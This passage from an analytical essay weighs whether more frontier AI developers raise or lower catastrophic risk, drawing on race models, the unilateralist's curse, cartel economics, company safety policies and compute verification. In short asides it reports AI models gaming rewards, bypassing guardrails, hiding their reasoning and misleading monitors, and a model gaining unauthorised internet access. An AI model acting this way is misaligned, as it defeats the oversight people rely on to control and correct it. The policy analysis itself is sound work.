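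Bostrom's argument rests partly on the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. If one person in a million is like this, the chance that a randomly chosen group includes at least one is 0.003 percent for 30 people and 63 percent for a million. The risk of deliberate mass destruction therefore depends less on the number of developers than on whether any of them publishes a sufficiently dangerous model.

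### The unilateralist's curse

A developer can be the weakest link without being malicious or careless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which each member can take an action that affects everyone. All want the common good, but each estimates the action's value with some random error. A harmful action goes ahead if just one member mistakenly judges it beneficial. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. The grazier Thomas Austin did so, thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

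The same formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose publishing a model's weights would do one unit of harm, and developers' estimates of its value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one unit. Each developer then has a 16 percent chance of believing that publishing would do good. The chance that at least one developer publishes is 40 percent if three have such a model and 99.4 percent if 30 do.

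A developer can correct for the unilateralist's curse by asking whether publication would still look good if everyone else in the group were more pessimistic. In one version of the model, a member of a group of four should act only if its estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. The group can also share evidence or take a majority vote. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the curse to frontier AI companies and concludes that even well-meaning ones need to police each other or share information.

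The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support this call for conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents often brought about what people now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. But Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The objection is a good reason to tolerate dissent in ordinary research but a much weaker reason to publish dangerous weights, because one very bad outcome could outweigh many good ones and nobody can undo it.

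### The case for several developers

A defence that everyone can copy is a best-shot good, meaning only one developer has to find it, so more developers help. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49 percent with three developers and 99.9 percent with 30.

Some developers would leave the search to others, as people did in the best-shot experiments. But each developer's chance of success would have to fall from 20 percent to about 2 percent before 30 developers did no better than the original three.

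Developers with different designs can also catch each other's mistakes. If two models each miss a software flaw 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it only 1 percent of the time.

Another argument for having several developers is that they limit each other's power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a merger of Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Such a project would have no Western rival able to detect misconduct and motivated to expose it. Its leaders could more easily make its AI secretly loyal to themselves. They also wouldn't have to sell their best models to anyone, whereas competing companies need to sell their models to survive. A government could require outside checks and wider access, but it could drop those rules later.

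Forethought, a research organisation, concludes that merging projects into one is "probably net bad" but stresses that it is very uncertain about this. Its researchers put the chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe below 10 percent, which is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher could accept everything they say about power and still prefer a single project.

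Security is also an argument for fewer developers, since thieves could steal a model from any of them. If each developer had a 5 percent chance per year of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a given year would be 14 percent with three developers and 79 percent with 30. A merged project would probably have better protection, but Forethought notes that it would also attract more serious attacks.

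People can get some of the benefits of shared power without building more AI systems. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes two groups that govern one system together. Each group might accept some public danger to further its own political aims but has little reason to accept danger to further the other group's, so joint control could restrain both.

### How good does the defence have to be?

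More developers bring both more danger and more chances of a defence. To compare the two effects, suppose developers search for a defence before the year begins, each with a 20 percent chance of success. If anyone finds it, everyone adopts it, and it reduces each developer's 1 percent risk of causing a disaster. The yearly risks are then:

| Developers | Disaster with no defence | Someone finds the defence | Disaster if it halves each developer's risk | Disaster if it cuts each developer's risk by 99% |
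|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 3% | 49% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 89% | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 26% | 99.9% | 14% | 0.3% |

The last two columns include the chance that nobody finds the defence. If the defence only halves the risk, every extra developer makes the world less safe. If it removes 99 percent of the risk, the world is safer with 30 developers than with one. It is safer with 30 than with three only if the defence removes at least about 95 percent.

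Few defences work that well, and it is optimistic to assume, as the example does, that this one arrives in time and that everybody uses it. In computer security, attackers can already exploit some flaws before users receive the fixes.

Whether defenders can keep up with even one determined attacker depends on how defences combine. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a contest in which the defending group is only as strong as its weakest member, while the attacking group is as strong as its best. In the simplest case, only one attacker exerts any effort. A company network fits this model if breaking into any one computer gives access to the rest.

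Layered defences are stronger. If an attack has to get past three independent barriers that each stop 80 percent of attempts, fewer than 1 percent get through. That may be enough against a gang that makes ten attempts, but if AI lets the same gang make a thousand, about eight will succeed.

In other cases partial protection is enough. Suppose each person with a new virus would infect three others. If air filters halve transmission, that number falls to 1.5. If 60 percent of infected people then stay at home and infect nobody, it falls to 0.6, and the outbreak dies out even though the other 40 percent don't stay at home.

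Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, wants more defences of this kind. In *d/acc* (2025) he calls for faster progress on technologies that protect people without relying on a central authority, such as air filters, quick virus tests and secure software. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks that a general defence against mass destruction by individuals would require extremely thorough surveillance. He sketches a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Buterin objects that central authorities are often a source of risk. He notes that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus was airborne.

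Buterin's plan needs time, so although he is a leading advocate of decentralised defence, he would not rely on it alone if powerful AI came soon. The criticism he found most compelling was that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, another three years after that. In that case, he would support making people legally liable for harm done with AI, including the owners of any equipment an AI hijacks, so that owners have a reason to secure it. If liability weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

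### Developers with the same weaknesses

The calculations so far assume that developers succeed and fail independently. In practice, they train on much of the same web text, read the same papers, and sometimes distil each other's models or build on the same open weights. If a model has a hidden flaw, models derived from it may have it too.

Suppose 30 developers belong to five families of models, and every member of a family succeeds or fails together. The 30 then count as only five:

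| | 30 independent developers | 30 developers in five families |
|---|---|---|
| At least one causes a disaster | 26% | 5% |
| At least one finds the defence | 99.9% | 67% |

In this example, shared weaknesses make disasters rarer, but each disaster involves six developers at once. Shared weaknesses also make backups less reliable. A hospital that uses one model to check another's work gains little if both were trained from the same teacher model.

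Real developers are probably more alike in their models than in their conduct. Distillation can copy a model's way of answering, including some of its mistakes, but it doesn't copy the original developer's security staff or its screening of users. Thirty companies with similar models could still each decide separately whether to publish weights. If so, similarity reduces the benefits of having many developers more than it reduces the dangers, though this is a guess.

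### Which danger matters most?

The developer that poses the greatest risk of accidents may be a fairly careful one with a very powerful model, rather than the most careless one. Fogelson and colleagues suggest estimating this risk by multiplying how often a model misbehaves by how much harm it can do, which grows as models improve. By this measure, a follower whose model misbehaves ten times as often as the leader's, but can do only a fiftieth of the damage, is a fifth as dangerous.

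The risk of misuse depends mostly on the developer that gives people the easiest access to a dangerous model. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark observes in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies that can screen requests and check who their customers are. Open weights undermine that assumption. Clark has an interest in this point because Anthropic sells closed models, but it is correct. Once one developer publishes a dangerous model, even if all the others are careful, they can protect people from it only by helping to build defences.

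It is harder to say whether more developers would raise or lower the risk from misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. If one such system could overpower everyone else, each new developer would make it more likely that someone builds one. If other AI systems could detect and stop it, their combined strength would matter more than any one developer's mistake. But they would need to act quickly, and they might miss the problem if they shared the same flaw.

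Having several developers helps most against the danger that one of them seizes power. Suppose the leaders of any project have a 5 percent chance of trying to take control of a country. A single project would have no rivals to resist the attempt. With three projects, the chance that at least one tries rises to 14 percent, but if rivals defeat nine attempts in ten, the chance of a successful takeover is only 1.5 percent. Three projects are safer than one as long as fewer than about a third of attempts succeed.

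Rivals can help prevent a takeover only if they are close enough to the leading developer to resist it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI might get to decide what happens to the world, and that this is more likely if progress is fast and concentrated. A rival a few months behind could help stop a slow takeover, but perhaps not one that took only a week. A rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the computing power might not be able to stop either.

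The remedies for these dangers conflict. Restricting powerful AI to one closely guarded project would protect against reckless developers, but it would also make a seizure of power easier. *ai centralization and the one ring* sets out to give only the case against centralisation, yet it accepts that decentralised development may make it harder to agree on high safety standards. A few developers under strict outside supervision would be a reasonable compromise, because they could check each other and a regulator could still watch them all. It would fail if one of them published a dangerous model or if developers outside the group caught up.

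### Harm without a failure

Even if every developer makes its AI safe and obedient, the systems can still cause harm in combination. Suppose 1,000 companies each file five claims a year in a court that can hear 10,000. Then each company gets an AI that drafts claims almost for free, and starts filing 50 a year. Every claim is honest and every AI does what its owner wants, but the court now receives 50,000 claims a year and can't hear most of them. No company can solve this by filing fewer claims, because its share is only a thousandth of the total.

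This is a summation problem. In the extreme form Bostrom describes, many people each gain slightly from an action that does slight damage, and the combined damage devastates civilisation. He thinks a private gain of less than 1 percent of income might tempt half the world's population. Doubling people's willingness to give up such gains would prevent the disaster only if the gain fell within a narrow range. Greater caution by one participant would do "basically nothing".

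The number of AI developers matters less here than the number of users. If one company supplied every litigant, it could limit how many claims its AI drafted. With 30 suppliers, litigants could switch to one that set no limit. Whoever built the AI, the court could also protect itself by charging a higher fee for each claim, though that would shut out some people with good cases and little money.

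## Does a crowded frontier make developers take more risks?

Close rivals give a developer a reason to test less and release sooner, and that reason is stronger the more the developer would gain by being first. Rushing gains little if rivals can copy the winner within months, but a crowded frontier is dangerous if being first brings a lasting advantage. The leading companies' conduct in 2026 doesn't clearly match either case. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, partly because rivals might not pause too, yet by the end of November both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work.

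### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is what the paper calls enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind whose AI works, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

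Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing safety just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)·s. It therefore holds back as long as:

(1 − e)·s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses s = Δ/e, the safest level at which no other team wants to overtake it, or complete safety if Δ/e is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

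With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If the second team improves until the lead is 0.1, the leader, though as skilled as before, cuts its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

Averaged over all the capabilities that teams might have, with µ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
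|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, teams know all capabilities | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 1, teams know no capabilities | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 0.5, teams know all capabilities | 42% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5, teams know no capabilities | 0% | 60% |

These percentages illustrate the paper's main findings, but they aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or e for real companies. The danger grows with the number of teams, the hostility between them and, more surprisingly, how much they know about each other. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are can't tell when a small cut in safety would win the race. If this is right, public leaderboards that rank every new model may make racing worse.

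Extra teams reduce the danger, however, if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the danger falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

### Does flattening make shortcuts more decisive?

If returns to compute diminish, a richer developer's advantage produces a smaller lead in capability, which the model represents as a lower µ. Lowering µ from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent for two fully informed teams with enmity of 1.

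But µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners, and diminishing returns can make both matter less. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing adds about 20 percent to the inference compute involved, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. A company that dropped such monitoring would have at most about a fifth more compute for training. That would put it ahead of a rival with 10 percent more compute but not one with ten times as much, however steeply returns diminish.

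As returns to pretraining flatten, a shortcut becomes more decisive if it improves models in some other way, such as through a risky training method whose gains haven't yet diminished. Reinforcement learning, which is behind much of the recent progress, may be one such method. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more capable models get better at gaming their rewards, sometimes by bypassing safety guardrails.

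### When winning is worth less

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first team to finish wins for good. In practice, followers have matched frontier models within months, so a winner's advantage may be brief. The model has no term for imitation, but lower enmity (e) can stand in for it, because a company loses less from a rival's success if it can soon copy the rival. The leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, so halving both the lead and the enmity leaves safety unchanged. A crowded frontier therefore reduces safety only if leads shrink faster than the value of winning.

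Later models make the reward more realistic. In *To regulate or not* (2019), companies choose in every round whether to pay for safety or skip it and move faster. The more often a company skips safety, the more likely it is to have a disaster, which harms only that company. Suppose two equally capable companies compete for a prize of 100. If both pay for safety, each can expect 50. If only one skips safety, it wins the whole prize unless it has a disaster, so skipping gives it a higher expected payoff whenever the chance of disaster is below 50 percent.

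*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models companies that share a market's benefits in proportion to their speed. If cutting corners makes a company 1.5 times as fast, it gets 60 percent of the benefits and its careful rival gets 40 percent. With no extra prize for finishing first, cutting corners is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 17 percent. A market where customers split their spending among similar models resembles this case more than a race with one winner.

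Both thresholds depend on the careless company suffering for its own mistakes. If it lost only a tenth of its reward in a disaster and other people bore the rest of the harm, it would come out ahead by cutting corners even if disaster were certain, because it would still keep 54. Liability would make the company bear more of the harm, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists it among the things that can stop competition from reducing safety.

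Companies could also make losing less painful by agreeing to share the profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such an agreement to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Sharing would help with commercial rivalry, but less with political hostility. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build AI first. For anyone who believes that, enmity stays high even when no profit is at stake.

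### When a short lead compounds

Quick imitation also gives less protection once AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a follower stays three months behind while research becomes eight times as fast. The leader is then ahead by as much progress as takes two years today. A lead that size could decide a military contest or let the leader do things the follower can't stop.

A lead may not compound like this if a shortage of chips holds up research, or if the follower can use its own AI to quickly work out what the leader did. METR estimates that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, which is far short of an eightfold increase. But a company that thinks the next few months will settle the outcome has a strong reason to race now, whether or not it is right.

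The case for relaxed competition is therefore strongest for ordinary products, where the reward is a few months of higher prices, and weakest for AI that could automate AI research, where an accident could also do the most harm.

### Which competitors cut corners?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players took more risks when they fell behind, which suggests that the pressure to take risks is greatest for those who are behind. In each round of the game, a safe choice moves a player forward one step at a cost, and an unsafe choice moves the player 1.5 steps. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds. The leader takes the prize, but each unsafe choice increases the chance of losing it. The experiment compared three levels of risk to test whether players responded mainly to the danger, their own taste for risk or their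 position in the race.

A player one step behind can catch up by making two unsafe moves if the leader plays safe. A crowded frontier puts more developers in that position. However, the players risked only their own winnings and didn't have to answer to engineers, regulators or customers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and has AI models play it. The AI players followed more extreme strategies than people did, which is a reason not to use them as stand-ins for real developers.

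### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

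Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, ties some commitments to what competitors do. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
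- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which a crowded frontier makes likely. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to it. It reasons that if only careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

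The first promise works much like the rule s = Δ/e, since Anthropic will be as careful as its lead allows. But while ignorance of rivals' capabilities makes teams safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, it weakens Anthropic's promises. They require clear evidence about competitors, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. But *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk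 of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions make OpenAI's clause harder to abuse than a simple promise to match rivals, though OpenAI judges whether it has met them. The clause also gets easier to trigger as more developers reach the frontier, because a careless release by any one of them is enough. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. By late September it was working on a new framework for safety in training, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, so the rules may be changing.

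### The pauses of 2026

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to a July safety test of its models that turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. When the two weeks ended, the largest planned run was still on hold. Chief executive Sam Altman said the delay would affect later releases but not the next one.

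OpenAI paused work a second time on September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models, until October 1. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company has tightened its controls since the incident. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause hurt its competitive position and that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind.

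If falling behind were all that mattered, OpenAI should have been especially unwilling to stop, because it trailed Anthropic in revenue at the time and some of its investors were complaining. But the attack on Hugging Face had embarrassed the company publicly, and a repeat could have done it serious harm. This fits the models in which a careless company is harmed by its own mistakes. 刘 quotes sceptics who suspected that the decision to stop was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders can't easily rule that out.

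Anthropic held back models instead of stopping training. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A week earlier, Mills had reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

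A developer that withholds a model loses sales, but its research doesn't necessarily slow. Companies still use the models they withhold, and an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with one. Followers can't train on the answers of a model they can't access. A pause in releases could therefore leave the developer further ahead, but the developer could still lose control of the model internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and said the company had also delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

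Amodei argues that competition can improve safety, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in it. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He has an obvious interest in the argument, and Anthropic's retreat in February shows that competition can also weaken safety. The Techkoll article *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

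### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that is ahead can use some of its lead to make its models safer and still stay ahead. If it leads by seven months and delays its next model by three, it will have a four-month lead, as long as its rivals don't speed up. Amodei says Anthropic has given up substantial parts of its commercial lead in this way several times.

Some precautions use up very little of a lead. With effective compute growing 14-fold a year, the rate used earlier, a 20 percent monitoring cost on all of a developer's training would set it back by:

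delay = ln 1.2 / ln 14 ≈ 0.07 years

That is about 25 days, and the developer loses them only once, because its compute keeps growing as fast as before. OpenAI's two pauses also add up to about 25 days. If each day of the pauses delayed progress by a full day, they used up about an eighth of a seven-month lead.

How long a developer can delay without losing its lead depends on which rival it is worried about. Followers were six to eight months behind in the first half of 2026. The lag was only 93 days on one index in December, and by that measure OpenAI's two pauses would have used more than a quarter of the lead. The leading American companies have almost no lead over each other. In July the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were one point apart on the Artificial Analysis index. If either company slowed down to use its lead over Chinese developers, the other would go ahead unless it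 slowed down too.

Anthropic and OpenAI's unreleased models may give them a longer lead over followers than these measurements suggest. But even the whole lead might not be enough time to learn how to control those models. If that took a year, a seven-month lead would cover a little over half the time needed. Researchers disagree about whether the problem can be solved at all, and some of the companies' employees think the companies should stop training new models.

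## Can many developers agree on limits?

If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to slow down together, neither would fall behind the other. But the companies behind them would keep advancing, so a limit on the leaders alone would probably last six to eighteen months. A lasting limit would need to include Chinese developers, who are missing from nearly every commitment the leading companies have signed.

### What changes when more parties join

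Economists worked out the basic problem by studying cartels, groups of companies that agree not to compete. Suppose N equally good developers agree to withhold their riskiest models and share the market equally. A cheat releases one anyway and takes the whole market until the others find out, d years later. The agreement then collapses, and competition wipes out everyone's profit. If developers value profit a year from now half as much as profit today, honesty pays as long as:

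1/N ≥ 1 − 2^(−d)

The left side is an honest developer's share of all present and future profit. The right side is the share that a cheat collects before the others notice. Solving for d shows how quickly cheating must come to light:

| Developers | Pairs of rivals that must trust each other | Longest safe delay before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 months |
| 10 | 45 | 8 weeks |
| 30 | 435 | 18 days |

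So with 30 developers instead of three, inspectors would have ten times as many companies to watch and would have to catch a cheat about 12 times as fast. The example leaves out the agreement's safety benefits, which give developers another reason to keep to it. But cheating would be more tempting if developers still made some profit after a collapse.

A developer may also do better by never joining the agreement, because it benefits from the other developers' caution and can win their customers. If every developer must consent, the limit can be no stricter than the least willing developer will accept.

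Real developers want quite different things. Gul describes the American frontier as a contest between three companies, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, including a phone maker, a university spin-off and the food-delivery company Meituan. An agreement would need only the developers that could soon reach the capability it covers, but diminishing returns make that group larger.

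### How long could the leaders hold out alone?

If the leaders stopped improving their models today and the followers carried on at their present pace, the followers would match the frontier after a delay equal to their current lag. The best estimate of that lag for early 2026 is six to eight months. The lag is four to seven months for hacking ability, and 93 days on the index that gave the shortest lag in December. After that, the leaders' restraint would no longer prevent anyone from getting the capability, and the followers would overtake them if the pause continued.

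These figures are too low if followers depend on copying the leaders, because their pace would drop once there was nothing new to copy. In the earlier example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute, growing 14-fold a year, caught up in about 10 months. Better algorithms supplied 2.8-fold of that growth. If the follower had learned all of them from the leaders and found none of its own, its effective compute would grow only fivefold a year:

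time to match = ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years

That is about 17 months, probably near the upper limit, since Moonshot and DeepSeek clearly find methods of their own. Followers could also keep training on answers from the leaders' last released models until they had nearly caught up. The leaders would gain more time if they also withheld their newest models. But a long halt might send customers, investors and staff to the followers, which would speed them up.

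### What companies have signed

| Agreement | Companies | Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | Z.ai, later MiniMax and 01.AI |
| Frontier Model Forum, mid-2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI) | None |
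| Paris Call, November 2026 | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them | None reported |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among them | None reported |

The Seoul commitments are the strictest on paper. Each company promised to set a threshold for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that threshold. But each company chooses its own threshold. Z.ai signed, and it didn't clearly break its promise by publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, which had fairly weak safety training. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba never signed, although DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that made domestic safety commitments in December 2024.

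The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, requires members to be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale and to have a proven commitment to safety, according to its *Membership* page. In March 2025, its members agreed to tell each other about threats, worrying capabilities and flaws in their models, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Arrangements like these are easy to keep because members give up little and don't have to hold a product back.

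Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the White House accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that the idea arose from a conversation at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. The one-page text calls for four layers of safety controls and sets no penalties. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

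In December the six signatories added deadlines. By the end of the month, each is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By January 31, minimum internal standards should follow, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Still, having an auditor at each company would be a first step towards the fast detection that a stricter agreement would need.

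The two European agreements are looser. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the Paris Call's signatories promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the ten Dumfries House Principles for "human-centred" AI grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

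Governments have cooperated less than companies have. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither step limited what developers may build. In October 2026 President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A campaign called Team Human is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

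### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American body to test the most capable models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a government agency supervises it.

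The body would choose benchmarks, and any model above certain scores would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking, biology, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved effective, these models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The rules could cover open and closed models from any country, and if the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

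Among rivals, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, called the plan thoughtful, according to Fortune (2026), and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it. Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote that everyone at the frontier now agrees that third parties should test AI systems, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. However, agreeing on testing falls short of agreeing to stop.

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that it's unclear why China would heed an American standards body. Access to the American market gives the body some leverage. It could keep a Chinese company from selling a model in the United States and stop American cloud companies from hosting one that failed its tests, but it couldn't recall weights that a developer had already published in China.

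The definition of a frontier model may cause more trouble. Hassabis wants the body to update the benchmarks as capabilities advance and to exempt models below the threshold. If the threshold rises with the frontier, a developer seven months behind may never reach it, even when its model can do what caused alarm seven months earlier. GLM-5.3, which is about as good as Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, could be exempt under such a rule. Fixed thresholds for the most dangerous skills would prevent this, but they would cover more developers every year.

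Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In July the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to start their own body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. FINRA has power because brokers need its approval to do business with the public. Three companies can set up a private group quickly, but it has no such power over a company that ignores it.

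A private body would also risk breaking competition law. American and European law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and an agreement to delay better models could count as that. A safety motive may not be a defence, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that competition would lead to unsafe work. Sharing information about dangerous flaws or agreeing on common tests carries less legal risk, especially if the companies don't discuss prices or release plans. A joint pause would be much safer legally if a government ordered it or exempted it by law.

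### Checking the chips

A developer that stops training needs some way to know that its rivals have stopped too. Large training runs take thousands of advanced chips for months, so several researchers have proposed inspecting the chips. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that each chip occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on, and that developers keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check whether the records accounted for the fingerprints. A developer could prove that it had kept to the limit without handing over its model.

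Falling compute requirements undermine limits on training compute. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP because a dangerous capability currently requires that much. Finishing such a run in three months takes about 32,000 H100 chips at 40 percent of their peak speed. If the compute needed for the capability falls 2.8-fold a year, about 1,500 chips will be enough after three years. At the 16-fold rate that MIRI measured, eight will be enough, and inspectors could not find every group of eight chips.

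Negotiators could lower the limit each year, but inspections would then have to cover universities and ordinary companies as well. Reinforcement learning makes inspection harder because a model generating practice attempts looks much like one serving customers. Inspectors would also need access to smuggled chips, which nobody has managed to count, and to Chinese-made chips, since Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on those.

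Chip inspections are more promising for slowing progress at the frontier. The next leading model will still need a large share of the world's best chips, even if matching last year's model takes far fewer. A cap on each country's total computing power would also limit how many copies of a model the country could run, and better algorithms would weaken that cap less than they would weaken a ban on one capability.

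### Two companies keep a secret

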